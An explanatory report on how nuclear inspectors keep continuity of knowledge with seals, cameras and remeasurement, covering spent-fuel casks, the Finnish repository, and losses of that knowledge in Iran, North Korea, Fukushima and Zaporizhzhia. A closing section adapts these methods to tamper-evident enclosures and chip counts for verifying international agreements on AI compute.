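A seal on a drum is of little use underground, where no inspector can reach it. Haddal and colleagues also advised against sealing the 56 disposal rooms in WIPP's eight panels. They recommended watching the four shafts, with two independent kinds of device on each. Pairs of radiation detectors can show inspectors whether a drum is going down or coming up.

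An operator digging new repository tunnels sends large amounts of rock to the surface and could hide a container in a load. Finch and colleagues suggested weighing loads and scanning their shapes, and advised against relying on any single method. The rock around the tunnels is the repository's containment, but it has no surface that inspectors can examine for holes. The IAEA therefore has the state declare a restricted zone where nobody may excavate, and monitors that zone for new digging. Safeguards on some waste may eventually end if the IAEA agrees that its nuclear material is too diluted to use or cannot practicably be recovered. Otherwise monitoring continues for as long as the safeguards agreement is in force, even after the repository closes.

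### The Finnish repository in 2026

Finland is closest to putting such a chain into operation for spent fuel. On 22 October 2026 its government licensed the waste company Posiva to operate an encapsulation plant and repository at Olkiluoto, the first such licence in the world, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reported that Posiva can't start disposal until the nuclear regulator, STUK, inspects the facility, and that Posiva still has tests to finish and has given no detailed schedule.

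The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, enough for about 3,300 canisters holding about 2 tonnes each. Spent fuel is typically around 1 per cent plutonium, so a single canister would contain more than one significant quantity, and inspectors would need to keep track of every canister.

OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) describes how the canisters are made. An iron core holds the fuel assemblies, and a copper shell 5 cm thick protects it from corrosion. The plant friction-welds the copper lid and checks the weld with electrical currents and ultrasound. The canisters for two of the Olkiluoto reactors weigh 24.5 tonnes, and Posiva will lower them about 430 metres underground and surround them with clay. The weld checks show only whether the lid is sound, so inspectors need the earlier records to know what the canister contains.

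Posiva plans to dispose of at most 60 canisters a year and to continue until the 2120s, although the licence runs only to the end of 2070. No safeguards device will last that long. If each model of seal lasted about as long as VACOSS, roughly 16 years, the repository would need about six generations of seals, and each change would have to leave no gap in the evidence.

Posiva must also preserve the essential disposal data for the state, which will take over responsibility for the fuel after closure. By then, nobody will be able to look inside a canister to correct a mistaken entry.

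### What inspectors can do when a cask's seals fail

Dual containment and surveillance requires a positive result from both the seal and the camera, so inspectors can't rely on the camera alone when the seal on a cask in dry storage fails. They must open the cask, examine it from outside or accept less assurance.

Opening the cask gives the best answer. For a cask of 61 boiling water assemblies, inspectors could do the measuring itself in about two hours, using PGET on 10 assemblies and the DCVD on the other 51. They would be certain to find any assembly missing 30 per cent of its pins, on Krieger and colleagues' assumptions, and would have at least a 0.9 chance of detecting a theft spread more thinly across the assemblies.

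Most of the cost comes from handling the cask and its fuel. The operator has to move the cask, cut or unbolt its lid, lift out the radioactive fuel, and later repack and reseal the cask. Both instruments measure fuel under water, so the site also needs a pond. If the reactor has shut down and the operator has dismantled the pond, the cask would have to go to another site, under new seals, to be opened.

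Measuring through the wall avoids all this but reveals much less. It is a reasonable way to look for an empty cask but a poor way to look for a partly emptied one. At some concrete silos, inspectors check for the gamma rays of caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, which confirms that spent fuel is present but not how much. Four missing assemblies are less than 7 per cent of a cask of 61, and caesium-137 decays by that much in about three years. To detect that loss, inspectors would need a precise earlier reading and an accurate correction for decay. Argonne counted the difficulty of detecting gross and partial defects among the main problems of long-term storage.

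Inspectors can also examine the cask instead of its contents. With the laser mapping system that the IAEA used in Canada in 2024, they scan the surface and compare it with an earlier scan to see whether anyone has cut and rewelded the cask. If the surface has not changed, the broken seal matters much less. The method requires a scan from before the seal broke, and it cannot reveal a theft before that scan.

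The cheapest choice is to attach a new seal, record that the contents are in doubt and wait. That may be tolerable for fuel bound for an encapsulation plant, where the operator will open the cask anyway and inspectors can then measure the assemblies. But the wait could last decades, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months. Until the cask is opened, the chance of detecting a theft during the gap depends on the surviving evidence. If the only evidence is from a camera with a q of 0.75, one theft in four would go unnoticed.

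Once a canister is underground, the only option left is usually to wait. Before the repository closes, the operator could in principle dig out the clay and bring the canister back up, but it would then have to cut open the welded copper shell and replace it. Resolving a mismatch before welding takes a few hours in the cell.

Much of the choice is made years earlier, when the operator buys the casks. Argonne recommended cask designs that make verification easier, a "fingerprint" of each cask that stays valid for a long time, and plans to replace seals and cameras periodically. Inspectors can take the fingerprint on the day they seal the cask, while they still know what is inside. If they wait until a seal has failed, they can record the cask's present state but have no trusted earlier reading to compare it with.

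## Places where continuity of knowledge was lost

Since June 2025, the IAEA has not known the location or condition of about 9 tonnes of Iran's enriched uranium. It also considers it impossible to reconstruct how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran has built since early 2021. The IAEA lost track of the centrifuges because Iran ended monitoring that it had accepted in 2015. It lost track of the uranium because of a war, and still cannot account for it because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

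### What the agency could monitor in Iran

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, covers nuclear material, so inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there until June 2025. They had no comparable access to the workshops that make centrifuges.

The agency gained access to the workshops through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, the agency applied C/S to the machines that make rotor tubes and bellows, parts of a centrifuge's spinning rotor, to check that Iran used the machines only as agreed. It also monitored uranium ore concentrate and heavy water, which some types of reactor need. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put the cost of this extra work at €10.4 million a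 year, including work under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider inspection rights.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021.

### Recordings that stayed in Iran

For the next 16 months the cameras kept running, but the agency could not see the footage. IAEA (2022) described a temporary understanding under which the agency serviced its equipment and the data stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency would collect the recordings and use them to reconstruct what had happened. This was a sensible way to preserve evidence during a dispute, but it could not give early warning, and it would work only if all the recordings survived.

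In June 2021, apparent sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Israel National News reported that Iran blamed Israel and removed all four of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors first saw the cameras again on 4 September. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), one camera was in pieces, another had severe damage and two seemed intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing. Those would have held pictures from before the incident, so the gap probably began before the damage. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over what these cameras had recorded.

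On 12 September, Grossi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, issued a joint statement that let inspectors service the equipment. Iran then admitted them everywhere except Karaj, according to International Crisis Group. Grossi said this broke the agreement. Iran's representative replied that the agreement did not cover Karaj because it was still under security and judicial investigation. Eslami had given a different reason at home, saying the cameras no longer needed to be there because the other parties to the nuclear deal had not kept their commitments (The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*).

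Iran let the agency install new cameras in December 2021, about six months after the incident. In a report that Iran Watch republished, the agency said it could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

On 8 June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove the rest of its JCPOA equipment. Over the next three days, inspectors removed 27 cameras, a continuous uranium enrichment monitor at Natanz, and a flow monitor at the Khondab heavy water plant (IAEA, 2022). Grossi said "forty-something" cameras stayed in Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The newspaper described Iran's withholding of the footage as a way to pressure the other parties to restore the deal. Murphy (2022) reported for Reuters that inspectors stored the cameras and their recordings under IAEA seals at a research centre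 in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan.

In September 2025 the IAEA said it would not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. Even a complete set of the sealed recordings would cover only the months up to June 2022. It is also unclear whether the recordings still exist, because the strikes of June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan.

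Before those strikes, inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed in the three declared enrichment plants. There were more than 20,000, in 125 linked groups called cascades, with about 160 machines in each. But inspectors could learn little from that count about how many centrifuges the workshops were making. If the agency estimated Iran's total production from records and raw materials, an error of only 1 per cent of 20,000 would leave 200 machines unaccounted for, more than enough for another cascade.

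### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The strikes damaged seven facilities that had held declared nuclear material. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June.

The agency's baseline was recent and nearly complete. Inspectors had been at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The agency estimated that Iran had a total of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 9,040.5 kg in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. For the last four weeks, the estimate relied partly on Iran's declarations and on how the plants had run in the past.

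The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. It contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The other 8 kg held less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Because so little was unverified, few stores would have been better suited to monitoring with seals and cameras.

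On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material from a safeguarded site. The agency has received no accounting reports on the material at the bombed sites since then. Iran may have moved some of it, and protecting it from bombs would be an obvious reason. But if inspectors found a storage room empty, they could not tell from that alone whether the uranium had been moved for protection or diverted.

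The agency had no baseline for one site. On 12 June, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine the plant the next day, but the bombing began first. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

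### What inspectors have seen since

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council decided that Iran's conditions had been met. In September, Araghchi and Grossi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran then admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor, but to none of the damaged ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). On 20 November the agency's Board of Governors demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

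Without inspectors on site, the agency turned to commercial satellite pictures. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to verify the material. Iran replied that the complex had suffered an illegal military attack, and did not grant access. Satellite pictures are weak surveillance because they can show a lorry at the entrance but not its load, and they can miss a short visit between satellite passes. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of the 60 per cent material was in the tunnels, but the agency had not verified this.

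The IAEA stopped its remaining inspections after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June and from 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent, so these visits checked some of the least sensitive enriched material in the country.

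In a report to the Board on 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted, but he did not say that Iran had diverted any. The agency could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported. These figures add up to the agency's estimate of uranium hexafluoride for 13 June 2025, because it has had no information since then to update it.

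### Iran's reasons and the agency's answer

In February 2026, Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By November it was citing public threats by the US president against its nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)). Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes.

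Grossi accepts part of this. He has repeatedly said that nobody should attack a nuclear facility, and his agency calls the situation unprecedented. But the agency holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. In a statement to the Board, the European Union cited the agency's view that there is no technical reason why inspectors cannot return (EEAS). In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Grossi has since proposed gradual steps towards normal inspections.

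Iran's fear has some basis, because continuity of knowledge requires a state to tell inspectors where its material is, and a state at war may think this information would help the other side choose targets. The agency told Iran in November that its inspectors would try to protect confidential information, but such an assurance cannot replace verification. As long as Iran keeps the location of its uranium secret, the agency cannot tell whether Iran is hiding it from bombers or from inspectors.

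### What a new measurement could restore

Inspectors could in principle measure the uranium again, unlike the missing record of centrifuge production. Suppose Iran produced a list of cylinders, each holding 25 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The list would have about 18 cylinders, each containing 15 kg of uranium-235, so a thief would need two to obtain a significant quantity. The sample-size formula gives 13 measurements for a detection probability of 0.9, and inspectors would surely measure all 18. The measurements might take only a few days. The hard parts would be getting a truthful list and reaching material that may lie under collapsed tunnels.

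If inspectors found all 440.9 kg of the declared stock, that would largely settle what happened to it. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret. If they found only 390 kg, the missing uranium could contain about 30 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombs had destroyed the missing cylinders. Inspectors could look for traces of escaped uranium in the damaged halls, but they might not be able to show how much had escaped.

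They would also have to ask whether Iran had enriched more uranium since the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that some centrifuges had probably survived, and that Iran would be more likely to enrich its 60 per cent material further than to build a large, unwieldy bomb from it. To rule out further enrichment, the agency would need to know how many centrifuges Iran has and where they are. It lost that knowledge years before the strikes, so even full access to the uranium would not restore all the assurance it had in early 2021.

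### North Korea's removal of seals in 2002

North Korea dismantled the agency's seals and cameras itself. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The agency monitored the shutdown with seals, cameras and inspectors based at the site. About 8,000 spent fuel rods were stored in the reactor's pond.

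On 12 December 2002, North Korea asked the agency to remove its equipment. Ten days later, North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras, and they finished across the shut-down facilities within days. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said it needed the reactor for electricity because the United States had stopped the oil deliveries promised in 1994. The United States had done so after accusing North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. The agency's Board condemned the removal of the equipment, called for its return, and referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003.

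Inspectors knew at once that somebody had tampered with the seals and cameras, but they could not take new measurements because North Korea had sent them home. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed all the rods, and in January 2004 it showed an American delegation the empty pond. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory who was in the group, estimated that the rods had contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities.

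Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. During those 21 months they could confirm that the plants were closed but not how much plutonium North Korea had separated while they were away. Their baseline had been incomplete from the start because North Korea, when it unloaded the rods in 1994, did not let inspectors select and preserve the ones that could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made earlier. Seals protected the rods for eight years but could not restore that missing information.

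### The damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three of its six reactors melted. Radiation and debris then kept International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors away from much of the fuel, although Japan continued to work with the agency.

In the storage ponds, the fuel assemblies were still separate items. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), finished removing the 1,535 assemblies from the Unit 4 pond in December 2014 and the 566 from the Unit 3 pond in February 2021. Once the fuel is in an undamaged pond, inspectors can again identify and measure each assembly. Full access to the fuel therefore took almost four years at Unit 4 and almost ten at Unit 3, because of wrecked cranes, rubble and radiation rather than a political dispute.

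The melted fuel can't be checked in the same way because it has mixed with metal and concrete to form an estimated 880 tonnes of debris, leaving no separate items to list or sample. The best the agency can do is watch the routes out of the buildings with cameras and radiation monitors. The strong radiation helps because it prevents anyone from removing the debris quickly or secretly.

TEPCO retrieved its first piece of debris, weighing less than a gram, in November 2024. As more comes out, technicians can put it in containers and measure each container, which would create a new baseline, though not as good as the old one. If the debris held 1,500 kg of plutonium, a 1 per cent error in the total would be 15 kg, nearly two significant quantities.

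### Interrupted data from Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in March 2022, and Ukrainian staff kept operating it under Russian control. The IAEA's monitoring equipment stayed in place, but its data stopped reaching Vienna several times, including from 30 May to 12 June and for about a week from 25 June. Ukraine blamed the Russian occupation for the interruptions.

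Once the connection returned, the agency could check whether the equipment's stored data covered the missing days, which is much less work than measuring the fuel again.

The agency still needed to send inspectors to verify the fuel, and in June 2022 Grossi pressed for a visit. Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, objected that a visit would legitimise the occupation. A team reached the plant on 1 September, and the agency has kept staff there since. In September the agency also reported that it had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern. Like Iran's sites, the plant was in a war zone, but inspectors regained access within six months.

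### Deliberate, accidental and wartime losses

| Evidence lost | Cause | Duration | Restored by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras at Karaj | Apparent sabotage, then Iran's refusal of access | About 6 months in 2021 | No |
| Production of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate in Iran | Iran's decision | Since February 2021 | No, and the IAEA says it can't be |
| Enriched uranium at Iran's bombed sites | Strikes, then Iran's refusal of access | Since June 2025 | No, but new measurements could restore much of it |
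| Spent fuel at Yongbyon | North Korea's decision | Since December 2002 | No |
| Spent fuel in the ponds of Fukushima Units 3 and 4 | Earthquake and tsunami | Almost 10 and 4 years until removal | Inspectors can measure it again |
| Melted fuel at Fukushima | Earthquake and tsunami | Since March 2011 | No |
| Data link from Zaporizhzhia | War | About 2 weeks for the interruption that began in May 2022 | Yes |

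Continuity of knowledge was lost at Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia for very different reasons, but in both places much of the fuel stayed in separate assemblies and the agency eventually regained access. In North Korea and Iran, the state kept inspectors out. This does more lasting damage than a broken camera, because given enough time the state can change the material itself, as North Korea did by reprocessing the rods.

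These cases provide little evidence of how well seals resist a secret attack. North Korea cut the seals openly, and Iran asked the agency to remove its cameras, so the agency knew immediately that it had lost evidence. A theft it never noticed would not appear in any list like this one, so the record does not show that q, the C/S detection probability, is high.

The cases show a weakness in any plan that relies on a large follow-up sample after a warning. If the state refuses access, inspectors cannot take the sample or find out whether anything is missing. The agency can report the refusal to its Board and the Security Council, as it did with North Korea and Iran, but reporting did not quickly bring inspectors back to either country's most sensitive material.

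### How often seals and cameras fail

The agency's published figures don't give a failure rate that an inspector could use to plan samples. The agency verified 26,000 seals in 2023, but that total doesn't show how many were broken. If one seal in 1,000 had given an unacceptable result, there would have been 26 such cases that year, compared with 260 at a rate of one in 100. Each case may require a new measurement, so the rate greatly affects the agency's workload.

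The closest published figure is the agency's equipment availability, which it reported in August 2025 as more than 99.9 per cent. This figure covers only technical failures, so it excludes the 27 working cameras that Iran asked inspectors to remove in 2022. The record of a country's centrifuge production can therefore have a gap of more than five years even when the equipment almost never fails.

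## Sealing AI server racks

The chips that train AI models are more like centrifuges than plutonium. They are machines, and what a country can do with them depends on how many it has and how long it runs them. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI development would therefore need a trustworthy count of chips, just as the IAEA needs a count of Iran's centrifuges. Researchers have proposed that inspectors establish the count on a first visit and then use seals, closed containers and cameras to keep it valid. No international agreement of this kind exists yet, and most published work consists of designs.

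### Why inspectors would need a list of chips

Companies train their largest AI models in data centres, where thousands of chips work together on one model for weeks or months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that states would have to check that operators' declared uses obey the rules and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

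One way to look for undeclared use is to account for every hour the chips could have run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which the operator records what its chips did. Inspectors check the entries, and the operator must then show that the unexplained hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips, which can run for 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors confirm how the operator used 20.6 million of these, at most 1 million remain for a secret project. But if the building holds 10,500 chips, the 500 undeclared chips supply another 1.08 million chip-hours. This more than doubles the chip-hours available for a secret project, and checking the registry would not reveal the extra chips.

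Inspectors at a plutonium store mainly look for missing material. In a data centre, they would also have to look for undeclared chips that the operator had added.

Missing chips matter because they may be running somewhere else. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. On 30 November 2026 the chip designer Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies each chip's location and authenticity. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Nvidia will also physically inspect equipment after delivery, but it has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules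 (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

Fleet Intelligence serves Nvidia and US export officials. A rival state would have to decide whether to trust Nvidia's answers, and a chip's location does not show whether anyone has altered the server around it.

### The baseline verification of a rack

A server rack is a tall metal frame that holds computers in flat trays, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 AI chips. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a design study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes each rack costs $4 million.

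The baseline verification would have to cover everything that later inspectors want to treat as unchanged. Inspectors would also learn about the operator's business from much of this verification.

| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What they learn about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Open the trays and count | Computing capacity, and roughly what it cost |
| Identity of each chip | Read serial numbers and request a signed reply from the chip | Age and model of the equipment |
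| Firmware | Compare versions and signatures with the manufacturer's records | Which known security faults the operator has not repaired |
| Network connections | Trace the cables and compare them with a declared diagram | Whether the operator built the racks for training models or for serving users |
| Monitoring devices | Check identities and seals, and test each device with a known signal | Possibly how busy the racks are |

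A chip signs its answer to a question with a private key, a secret number stored in the chip. Inspectors can verify the signed answer without learning the key. Scher and Thiergart considered protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could give false answers that appeared to come from the chip.

Firmware is the code that starts a device and controls its basic functions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that devices with Secure Boot run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Some devices also refuse to return to an older version. But manufacturers keep most chip designs secret, so auditors find it hard to confirm what the firmware does. A valid signature shows only where the code came from, so an inspector who distrusts the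 manufacturer would be like someone who seals a container without measuring its contents.

The network cables reveal what an operator uses its racks for. MIRI estimated that a group of eight racks answering users' questions needs only a few gigabits per second to the outside, while training can require extremely fast links between groups. A competitor would like to know how an operator divides its racks between these uses.

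As with plutonium, more precise checks take longer. Counting trays would reveal a missing server, much as a simple instrument reveals an emptied container. To find an undeclared hard drive, inspectors would have to open the server. To find an altered component, they could X-ray components and compare the images with those of known good examples. MIRI also suggested that inspectors take some equipment apart completely, but doing this to 10 racks would dismantle or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

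As a rough estimate, suppose inspectors need 90 minutes per rack to read the identities, check the firmware and trace the cables, plus 20 minutes to open and examine each of the rack's 18 chip trays. A full check then takes 7.5 hours per rack. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 1,390 such racks, so inspectors would spend about 260 person-days on the quicker checks alone, or 1,300 if they also opened every tray. For comparison, the IAEA's ceiling for routine inspections of a facility with plutonium starts at 450 person-days a year.

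Inspectors could save time by examining the racks during installation, when technicians are already handling the trays, or at the factory. A factory check would not interrupt the data centre's work, but inspectors would have to keep the racks under seal during transport, as they do with casks of spent fuel.

### The enclosure, part by part

Petrie and Aarne considered enclosures for anything from a single chip to a rack or a whole data centre. Designers can finish a large enclosure sooner because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, and it can follow the standard dimensions of a rack. But it has more surface for inspectors to examine, and the more chips it contains, the sooner somebody will have to open it for a repair.

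*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small-scale version, in which an AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. If someone interferes with the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign valid statements. The mechanism could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne thought that, for checking past behaviour, it was enough for the enclosure to show evidence of tampering, as a nuclear seal does.

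MIRI designed the large version, a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks. It is meant mainly to ensure that data enter and leave only through cables that inspectors monitor, so the metal has to block radio signals as well as people. The design needs about 68 square metres of 1 mm steel, which would weigh 534 kg and cost $310 to $445 before fabrication. Inspectors could also check the panels for cuts and new welds, as they do with a drum or a cask.

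A mesh of fine conductors inside a wall can reveal damage, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which a sensor measures continuously. Manufacturers already protect small cryptographic devices in similar ways. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest security rating under the FIPS 140 certification scheme. They knew of no public report that anyone had broken these products, but thought a state could probably compromise even the best enclosures available.

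A seal would join each rack door to its frame. Because technicians often open racks for maintenance, active seals would suit racks better than passive ones.

Unlike a drum of plutonium, a server rack needs openings for cables and cooling. Its 72 chips can each release up to 1.2 kW of heat, about 86 kW in total. MIRI proposed running cables, water and air through channels with at least two right-angled bends, which weaken any signal passing through, and fitting honeycomb mesh over the air openings. Petrie and Aarne suggested passing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no direct line of sight to the inside. For liquid cooling, they suggested a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

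Power cables can carry signals too, so they need filters that pass ordinary mains current and block higher frequencies. These filters are sold commercially, mostly made to order, and MIRI expected them to be among the largest material costs. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone drilled through the floor.

Petrie and Aarne proposed sensors inside the enclosure that would detect radiation, laser light or unusual temperature changes, with a battery to keep them working if the power fails. Another type of sensor detects new objects by measuring changes in how radio waves reflect inside the enclosure. Researchers had built a prototype but had tested it only with metal probes. Each chip could also send a regular "all OK" signal, like the state-of-health data from the IAEA's cameras, so that inspectors could investigate any chip that stopped sending it.

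Cameras outside the enclosure would show who opened the doors and what they carried. Data centres usually have cameras, but these belong to the operator under inspection. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
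|---|---|---|
| Panels and doors | Shielded rack enclosures that protect secret data | A low-cost version around eight high-power racks |
| Seals | Passive and electronic seals from nuclear safeguards | A maintenance procedure for racks that technicians open often |
| Wall with a conductive mesh | Versions for small cryptographic devices | A version for a rack that also lets out its heat |
| Power filters | Commercial filters, mostly made to order | Mass production at a lower price |
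| Radio sensor inside the box | A prototype tested with metal probes | Tests around working AI servers |
| Cameras | Operators' security cameras | Cameras that foreign inspectors can trust |

Some operators may buy part of this equipment for their own protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded enclosures, built to a US National Security Agency specification, around racks that process the models it protects. MIRI reported tests in which some existing enclosures of this kind weakened radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. But an AI rack needs much more air, power and cabling than those enclosures were designed for, so an enclosure built for one may not block signals as well.

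An operator using a security enclosure to keep spies out would hold the keys itself. Under an agreement, the operator is the party that might cheat, so the inspectors would have to control the seals and know about every opening. The same steel panels can serve both purposes, but the access rules have to be different.

MIRI put the cost of materials at between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. For the data centre with 100,000 chips, the materials would cost between $6 million and $26 million, compared with $5.6 billion for the racks. Petrie and Aarne guessed that operators might ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, and 5 per cent if regulations required it, so the materials are affordable. But MIRI's figure excludes the wages of guards and inspectors, which could exceed the cost of the materials.

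### How far the proposals have come

In 2023 Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the working paper on verifying AI agreements, studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI treaties. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI rules could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon each method could be ready. They thought inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stayed there, but that most other methods would need years of research. One exception was a form of tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

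Work on enclosures became more detailed in 2025. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, a small project for an industry that pays $4 million for a rack. They recommended having outside testers attack the result and designing maintenance procedures so that nobody could use a repair to disguise tampering. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, compared enclosures of different sizes.

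Baker and colleagues grouped verification methods into six layers: features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They called the layers largely independent and argued that each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They listed tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved engineering problem for the sensor layer, not as a separate layer.

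As with dual C/S, two layers are independent only if no single fault can disable both. Taps and power sensors inside the same enclosure would not be independent, because one breach could disable both. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies do not depend on the enclosure, so they would add more protection than another device inside it.

The MIRI design followed in May 2026, after three weeks of research. Its author expected states to build a prototype and have testers attack it before relying on the design. Another working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, requires guards, access controls and inspections, and does not rely on seals alone to defend against tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites Happel's proposal from the same year for tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips.

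Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported for TIME that a small group of engineers was working on verification technology by August 2026. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged that the tools were still not ready to deploy. He described himself as a non-expert, but his assessment fits the state of the MIRI design. He expected that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

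### Where the comparison with nuclear stores fails

An unopened container of plutonium should be the same next year as it is today, but an unopened server rack changes all the time. The operator loads new software, replaces the model and may update the firmware, all over the network and without breaking the seals.

A seal on the door shows whether someone has opened the rack, and a camera shows whether someone has wheeled it away. Neither detects new firmware installed over the network, so inspectors would also need to recheck the firmware's signature at each visit or have the chips report it regularly.

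The enclosure still makes that report more trustworthy. Petrie and Aarne noted that Secure Boot is harder to get around than ordinary software but does not resist every physical attack. If an intact enclosure shows that nobody has reached the chip, inspectors have more reason to believe the chip's signed report. The report also covers changes that the enclosure can't show.

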